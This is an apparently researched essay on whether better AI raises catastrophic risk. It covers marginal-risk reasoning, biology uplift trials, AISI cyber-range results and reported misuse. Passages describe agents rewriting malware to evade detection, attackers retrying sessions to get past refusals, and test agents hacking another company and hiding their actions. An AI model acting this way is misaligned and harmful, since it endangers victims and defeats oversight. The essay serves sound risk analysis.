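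This is part of a general preference for *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm, over *nonproliferation*, limiting how many people can get powerful AI. Nonproliferation includes export controls, licences for AI developers and bans on open-weight models. Resilience includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

They have several reasons for this preference. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. Criminals could ignore the licences while the people who protect hospitals and power stations obeyed them. If only a few companies may build AI, thousands of products will depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because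 so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

These are good reasons to doubt that governments could keep a capability scarce for decades, but they are less persuasive against a short delay. If restricted access gives software companies six months to fix their worst flaws before criminals get the same tool, it has helped, even if the restrictions later fail. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that some ways of building resilience could backfire. For example, releasing open models spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Open release can also backfire without superintelligence, because a developer can't take back the copies after discovering that a model is very useful to attackers.

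### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

After the incidents of summer 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds about three things. They had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, rather than during widespread use. They had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. And they had underplayed *jaggedness*, the tendency of AI to be much better at some tasks than others, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

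They have become less optimistic in other ways too. In the 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. They now say that control isn't a solved problem. They think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that as agents improve, people will be able to control them only if they invest enough in better methods. *AI as Normal Technology* said that automated searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting such tools would be counterproductive unless this balance changed. They now find it plausible that better agents will change it.

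The admission about testing is the hardest to reconcile with the guide's main thesis that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. An agent that hacks another company during a test does damage before any customer has used it. A defender of the thesis could reply that an agent with a route to the internet is already deployed in the relevant sense, and that somebody had to leave the route open. That would save the thesis, but it would also make the chain from capability to harm much shorter than the one electricity took decades to pass through.

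They think that many of their distinctive claims have held up, including the *continuity hypothesis*, the idea that AI's abilities and effects develop gradually enough for people to notice and respond. The agents' bad behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a fair description of 2026 but a weaker guide to later years, because better agents will probably also be better at hiding what they do.

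### Does AI spread slowly?

*AI as Normal Technology* bases much of its reassurance on the claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in unexpected ways. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

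The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes almost all of this. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to surpass any limit people predict for it. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor judge the spread of AI by the most cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive users set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy prediction software, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without institutional involvement. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also considers working hours a poor measure of influence, because a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

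Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that this response mostly doesn't address their argument. They are partly right, because a doctor can start using a chatbot immediately while the hospital takes years to reorganise around it. But expected harm depends on who adopts AI quickly. Slow adoption limits accidents because organisations give AI fewer tasks, but it limits misuse much less, because a thief doesn't need an organisation's approval to use AI.

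Slow adoption can even make misuse worse. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool may be just as slow to adopt one that finds security flaws in its network. Narayanan and Kapoor are calm about the economy because they expect AI to spread slowly, but slow spread could also delay the resilience they recommend. They propose incentives for defenders to adopt AI, which would have to work quickly.

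### Can anyone keep the list up to date?

AI developers' safety frameworks typically focus on a narrow subset of severe and irreversible risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The frameworks set thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has enough protection. Focusing on specific risks is practical because nobody knows how to test a model for danger in general.

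A general ability may create new dangers faster than anyone can add them to a list of specific misuses. If a company teaches an AI to use a web browser, that one skill can be used to commit fraud, harass neighbours and order chemicals. Such a list also tends to miss dangers that come from combining skills that look harmless on their own.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that rogue agents bring an endless list of risks. They have a point about catastrophes, where the same few dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, come up repeatedly. They singled out cyberattacks as urgent because agents can carry them out without human help, unlike most crimes. But they still underestimated how soon cybersecurity would become urgent, even though it had been on the list of dangers for years.

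Lists of smaller harms have a worse record of prediction, according to the guide. "AI psychosis", its example of the harm that overly flattering chatbots can do, surprised most observers, while the manipulation of elections by AI, which many people had thought imminent, hadn't materialised by 2025. The guide concludes that people shouldn't rely on prediction and should build resilience against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

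Many protections work against dangers that nobody has named. Backups help a company whether an agent deletes its data, a criminal encrypts it or the building burns down. But a society that prepares for dangers it can't list is preparing for the growth of capability in general, which the argument for specific dangers treats as harmless. That argument is still good advice about where to spend most of the money. It also gives good reason to doubt that every new capability adds to expected harm, since many capabilities lead to no danger that anyone can describe. But it doesn't show that total expected harm isn't rising, and in cybersecurity Kapoor and Narayanan themselves see enough evidence of a coming rise in attacks to want urgent action.

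### Only marginal risk counts

A new AI model that explains what any search engine can find may add almost no danger, however alarming its answers look. Similarly, a fourth copy of a chemistry textbook does very little for a poisoner in a town where three libraries already have it. It would be a mistake to blame the model for all the harm that people could do with its answers.

*AI as Normal Technology* makes an argument of this kind about biological weapons. Terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online. They add that existing defences, such as limits on access to dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. Defences of this kind may well work, but we may need more of them. If a screening system misses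 1% of dangerous orders, and AI enables ten times as many people to place one, ten times as many will get through.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure a model's total risk with confidence, but a company can often compare the model with a *baseline*. The difficulty is choosing the baseline, which could be a person working without AI, the technology of 2023, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

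*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares two baselines for measuring how much risk a new model adds. A *pre-AI* baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. AI developers have not consistently specified which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every model may appear to add little risk while the total grows.

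For example, suppose a company will release a model only if it adds less than 10% to the risk, and each model adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it. Every model passes when compared with its predecessor, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher than at the start. If the company had compared each model with the original baseline, the second release would have failed because the risk would have been 10.25% above that baseline.

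Competition makes the problem worse. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models in the safety frameworks in force in October 2025. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards stayed stronger than the competitor's. Meta's framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario wouldn't occur without that model. On a literal reading, two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither would count as critical, because a terrorist could use the other company's model instead.

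A company that relaxes its safeguards in this way assumes that bad actors know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions. The reasoning is weaker still for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice will harm its own users even if a competitor's chatbot already does the same. Williams and colleagues can't imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival has had more fatal crashes.

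*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, objects to the whole idea of marginal risk. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. The post also points out that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10% a month.

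One commenter answered with a calculation to show how little an extra developer may add to the risk. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is then 89.28%, compared with 86.4% for two developers, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points.

The commenter called this a terrible scenario, and it shows why marginal risk can't be the only thing that counts. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 points to the risk the other two would have created anyway. Those three contributions total 8.64 points, so by this measure no developer is responsible for the other 80. The example is about an AI that kills people by itself, but the arithmetic is similar for misuse whenever an attacker needs only one dangerous model.

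Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If a tool is already on everyone's computer, banning a copy of it achieves little. But someone who wants to know whether AI has made the world more dangerous needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before modern AI. They also need to know how much those tools helped. Hardly anyone could remove an appendix with a surgery textbook, even though the book is easy to get. An AI that answers questions and spots mistakes might or might not get a beginner much further than a book with the same facts. Researchers can test this by giving some beginners an AI and others only the internet, then comparing how far each group gets.

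## Do controlled tests show that better AI makes serious harm easier?

Researchers call this kind of experiment an *uplift trial*. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with other available means. As in a drug trial, the researchers randomly choose who gets the AI. They give everyone the same task and count the successes in each group. People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, perhaps by being more determined or better with computers. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so a large gap between the groups probably comes from the AI. The control group, which doesn't get the AI, can still use the internet because a would-be attacker already has it.

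In controlled tests, volunteers do a harmless task that takes similar skills to building a weapon, because no ethics board would let them build one. How much we can learn about weapons from the results depends on how similar the skills are.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of this sort took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* ("LLM" stands for large language model). They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience free use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, a skill that particularly worries people concerned about engineered pandemics.

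The study randomly assigned 77 of the volunteers to use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had search engines, online textbooks and videos. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI. For the tasks themselves, they were told only the result to aim for. To limit bias, the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the research group, Active Site, registered its main measure of success in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, was one of two funders but had no authority over the design.

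The main measure was whether a volunteer completed all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The AI group looked better on smaller measures. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. This fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but the difference was significant among the 128 volunteers who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate for 21 of them. AI seems to have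 helped people get started and get further without helping more of them reach the end.

Both groups of volunteers named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how to handle it. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that the AI was helping them, while people in the internet group, who couldn't use AI, became more convinced that it would have helped.

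### No effect, or an effect too small to see?

The two groups' results differed by one person, and the main result is compatible with a wide range of effects. Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate with the internet alone at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6%, which would make AI a serious hindrance, to about 17%.

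The team had planned for far more people to finish, assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI. A panel of biologists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI is no help to beginners, but the panel clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with it.

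Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. In the formula for expected harm, raising an attacker's chance of success by 42% raises expected harm from misuse by 42% if nothing else changes. That increase would be a nuisance for petty fraud but very serious for a pandemic, and the results of the largest trial yet are too imprecise to distinguish it from no effect.

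The volunteers also didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, and the organisers had simplified some of the work. AI might help an attacker either more or less with these missing parts than with handling cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve.

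### The same models on written tasks

A computer-based experiment from the same month had much more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific training and some programming experience, did longer computing tasks and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

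Beginners with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that number is an *odds ratio*, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, so beginners with AI still got more than four fifths of the answers wrong. The effect is still large, and its 95% interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

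The questions were hard even for experts, who scored 22.2% without AI on a test of practical virology. Beginners scored 27.7% on the same test with AI and 5.1% without it. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time.

The exception among the eight sets is informative. On a long virology problem, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, which is no real difference. The organisers had given everyone the published paper that contained most of what they needed. Once somebody had found the right source for them, AI had little left to add. (A mistake in the written instructions makes this result less reliable than the others.)

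Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so Zhang's team did not simply have better AI. The laboratory volunteers even used the models without the usual filters. They also had enough time, with 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

The kind of task is a better explanation. A written question needs only a correct answer, which an AI can supply. In a laboratory, the beginner still has to put the answer into practice, notice when something looks wrong and ask a sensible question about it. Models also often got details wrong in the task that depended most on exact genetic sequences. The scoring differed too. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for every correct answer, while the laboratory volunteers had to succeed at all three central tasks, so those who failed the hardest got no credit for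 the easier ones.

Even on written tests, the best AI working alone often beat beginners who were using several AIs. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the AI scored 49.2% and the beginners scored 25.3%. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a typical beginner will do with its help, even before counting the gap between knowing how to do a task and being able to do it.

### Beginners, experts and rare attackers

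By mid-2026, researchers and AI companies had published about eleven trials that compared people with and without AI on biological tasks. Most were small, and most took place at a desk. Apart from Hong and colleagues' trial, only one took place in a laboratory. It had ten participants and found a slight benefit from AI that could easily have been due to chance.

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND asked people to plan a biological attack on paper, and found that AI made no significant difference to the quality of the plans. OpenAI got a similar result that year with GPT-4. When Anthropic ran a similar test with beginners in 2025, AI made their plans somewhat better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic found the clearest effect in 2026, when it tested biologists with doctorates. Those with its newer models scored 0.64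 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but assessors didn't consider any plan fully workable.

Some of the apparently steady progress may come from changes in the trials. RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused to help, whereas OpenAI supplied a research version that refused less. The participants and tasks also changed, so the results are too different to show a reliable trend.

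Anthropic's result supports a common objection to testing beginners. A beginner is so far from making a biological weapon that a lot of help may achieve nothing, while an expert may be missing only one step. Experts can also tell when an AI is wrong. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained 0.88 points out of ten for accuracy and students only 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. But in a smaller trial by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, trained biologists did slightly worse with AI, partly because it misled them with invented facts about a subject they didn't know.

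The usual reply is that beginners far outnumber experts, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose one expert and 1,000 beginners want to cause a pandemic. If AI raises the expert's chance of success from 10% to 20%, that adds 0.1 expected attacks. If it raises each beginner's chance from zero to one in 10,000, that also adds 0.1. To decide which group matters more, researchers would therefore have to estimate a chance so small that they would expect only one success among 10,000 beginners.

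Randomised trials are badly suited to measuring such small chances. Suppose one beginner in 1,000 could do the work unaided, and two in 1,000 could do it with AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group, with every participant spending eight weeks in a laboratory. Attackers also differ from volunteers. They may be more determined, spend years on the work and use several tools, but they may also be less stable and have no laboratory. A trial can't show how many such people there are, or whether AI leads more of them to try.

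A trial can test claims about ordinary people, such as "anyone with a chatbot can make a virus." That claim was false in the summer of 2025, when 73 of the 77 people with chatbots didn't complete the central tasks, even in a laboratory stocked for them. The objection about experts is right that they should be tested next. Researchers don't appear to have published any laboratory trial of AI with experienced participants, although an experienced biologist who is missing one skill is probably the person AI could help most.

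### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking takes no manual skill, so an AI that can run programs can carry out an attack itself. This lets researchers test it without recruiting people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks of computers. It places an AI agent on the network, gives it a goal such as taking over a particular part of it, and records how far the agent gets.

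These tests compare one model with another on the same network, with no control group of people using search engines, so they measure what the AI can do alone rather than how much it helps a person. For hacking, though, the two are closely related, because a beginner with unrestricted access to the agent could just give it the goal. The agent's success rate is therefore a rough minimum for what that beginner could achieve against the same network.

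AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a small network that imitates a weakly defended company. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model was given access to the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but was uncertain whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

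AISI then built harder networks. By December, two models had beaten the hardest, "Zero Energy", which has stronger security. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it also has no deliberately planted way in.

| Simulated network | Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
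| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs because an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. Twelve runs would be far too few to compare 5.2% with 6.6%, but they are enough here because, if the runs are independent, a model that succeeds in all 12 very probably has a true success rate above 75% on that network.

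*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 hours. The five hours in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is not typical. Once a model succeeds every time, further progress lowers the cost of each success. At these medians, $10,000 would pay for about 23 attacks with the earlier model and 59 with the later one.

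The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't measure what an ordinary customer can get from them. The simulated computers were running automatic protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to an alarm. Zorz adds that a network setup mistake let the models skip an early stage of the attack. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today.

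The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. A 15-hour run gives a competent security team 15 hours to notice it, provided someone is on duty. The accidental head start matters less for comparing models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too and still failed every time. Other conditions made the task harder than it might be for a real attacker, who could spend more money, give the agent better tools or step in when it got stuck.

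Switching off the safeguards in tests is also fairly realistic, because users can remove them from open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On The Last Ones, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 didn't complete the network, but it got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier, for an estimated $46 a run instead of $85. AISI stressed that the gap might widen, because open-weight developers had yet to match the spring's large improvements in closed models.

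### A jump or a smooth rise?

Any test that requires a long series of steps can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump from no successes to success every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't retry, it completes all of them 3% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 72% of the time. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. That is a solid improvement, though less dramatic than the difference between three takeovers and none.

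The jump is still real, because expected harm depends on how likely an attacker is to complete the whole attack. Steady improvement in the attacker's reliability at each step can raise that probability very quickly.

Shorter tasks give a better view of the underlying skill. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year.

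Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks were no longer hard enough. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The Zero Energy results make a one-off less likely, although they come from a different kind of test.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen other tests of hacking skill and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit known flaws, and the improvement there was clear. The improvement in finding flaws was much less clear. Twenty-one large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than in a typical month of 2025, but they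 were also spending far more on looking for them. In the software library curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Only one of Epoch AI's tests is explicitly about defence, so the scores can't show how the balance between attackers and defenders is changing.

Progress was uneven even within attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, ran a set of challenges that use real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results.

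| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels only roughly indicate how difficult a challenge is for a model. Still, the newer model improved a great deal on three of the four levels and not at all on the elite level, so a test using only elite challenges would have shown no change.

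The tests show AI's hacking ability rising fast, with at least one jump above the trend. AI also gave a large benefit over the internet on written biology tasks, but researchers could not detect with confidence any effect on beginners working in a laboratory. Part of the difference is probably that a hacking agent learns within seconds whether a command worked and can try again for pennies, while a biologist may wait days to discover that the cells have died.

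But the laboratory trial is also older than AISI's latest tests. It ended in August 2025, when no AI could finish an attack on even AISI's small network. If AISI had stopped testing then, its results on complete attacks would look reassuring too. Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with a 2026 model.

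## Has real misuse grown as AI has improved?

Evidence on real misuse comes mostly from AI companies and governments. Tests of an AI's hacking skill don't measure how many criminals use it or how much damage they do. Companies can see what their users ask for, but rarely what happens to the victims. Governments hear about the damage, but often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. Both reported more serious AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026, but it is harder to tell whether better AI caused the increase.

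### 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated detectors and human investigators had found the accounts. The team left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. They then scored each remaining account out of 100 using ARiES, the method described earlier.

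About 33% of the accounts scored medium risk or higher in the first six months, and 56% did in the next six. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In principle, better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 dangerous users and 600 less dangerous ones misuse an AI in each half-year. If the company gets better only at catching the dangerous ones, they will make up a larger share of the users it catches, even though misuse hasn't changed.

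| Half-year | Dangerous users caught | Less dangerous users caught | Dangerous share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 of 300 | 200 of 600 | 33% |
| Second | 255 of 300 | 200 of 600 | 56% |

The share rises exactly as it did in the study, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

Guru and colleagues also cite changes in what people asked for. Between the two half-years, requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing fell by 8.6%, while attempts to list the user accounts on a target's system rose by 8.9%. Such attempts usually mean that the attacker is already inside. This looks like a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but the data come from the same accounts, so better detection of dangerous users could also explain the change. Running the newest detectors on the records from the first half-year would be a stronger check. If the share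 there stayed near 33%, better detection would no longer be a good explanation.

Most users still wanted help with preparation. The team found 560 who used the model to develop malware, and only 54 who used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone. The scoring method may explain part of that gap, because it gives such methods the most weight.

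The users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and compared it with what was left, the correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the differences in the rest of the score. If that holds for attackers in general, a company can't assume that its unskilled users are harmless.

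This finding may not hold, because of how accounts got into the study. Investigators are least likely to notice unskilled users who ask for nothing very dangerous, and leaving them out makes skill and danger look less closely related than they are among all malicious users.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Its boldest claim about hacking is that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks.

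One case involves a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. It went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make parts for military drones. Its AI agents checked whether security software detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the instructions. In one intrusion, the group stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

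The criminals in another case were less selective about their victims. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then collected more than 2,100 login tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The operators often gave the AI a general aim and left the details to it, sometimes without understanding the systems they were stealing from. Some also stole their victims' access to AI services and used it for further attacks, so the victims paid for the computing.

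AI helped both groups, but their members weren't beginners. The spies had custom tools, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. A lone activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations fits the claim better. This person used stolen access to Claude and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. But even the activist had built a custom tool to find exposed passwords to AI services. Two Chinese undergraduates belonged to a group that found more than a dozen possible unknown security flaws in one month, but one of the students had interned at a security company.

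The cases therefore more strongly support the claim that a few people can now do the work of many than the claim that anyone can do it. Even the first claim matters, because a small group that can do more work needs fewer willing helpers.

A case from the security company CrowdStrike comes closer to an unskilled attack. An attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. The attack required very little skill, although the attacker may have been an expert trying to save time.

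Anthropic judges that campaigns like those in its report would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but there is no control group, and the company chose these cases because they were notable and new. The cases are good evidence that such attacks are possible, but not of how common they are or how fast they are spreading.

### The models that attackers didn't use

All but one of the misuse cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The other was a case of illicit distillation that involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which it attributes partly to their safeguards.

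Mythos Preview was the first model to take over AISI's small test network, yet in the months after that result, none of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's report involved it. This is evidence against the idea that misuse automatically follows capability. If each new capability promptly added to misuse, the model best at hacking should have been used in at least some of those attacks.

Anthropic's evidence doesn't clearly refute the idea that misuse grows as AI improves. Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds, and the people who get past the strongest safeguards may also be the best at hiding. The company also has an interest in announcing that nobody misused its best products. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are families of models that improve with each version, so misuse of Opus could still have grown because Opus got better.

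Criminals have tried to get access to stronger models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, trying more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Every attempt failed. The attackers presumably expected a better model to help them, and they are better placed to judge that than most commentators.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, might also bring strong capabilities to attackers indirectly, because it may help to produce a similar model with weaker safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI laboratories of copying its models in this way. The largest campaign, aimed at Opus models, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

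Many attackers don't yet need the best models. CrowdStrike's analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many of these groups use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, Johnson reports, and if a model refuses, they can start a new session and try again. Much of today's misuse therefore depends on the capability of the best model an attacker can get cheaply. Since open-weight models lag some months behind the best closed ones, a new capability might add nothing to misuse in the month it appears but add substantially to it the following year.

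### What officials have seen

Governments were slower than Anthropic to report a rise. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers then fixed flaws at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. At the start of November, experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws at a rate that matched the surge in discoveries, Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

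Three weeks later, on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This could be consistent with the earlier reports. If existing hackers start using AI, AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total changes little. It can also take weeks for incidents to reach an agency and for its staff to see a pattern. But the NCSC gave no figure, so nobody outside the agency can tell how large the rise was.

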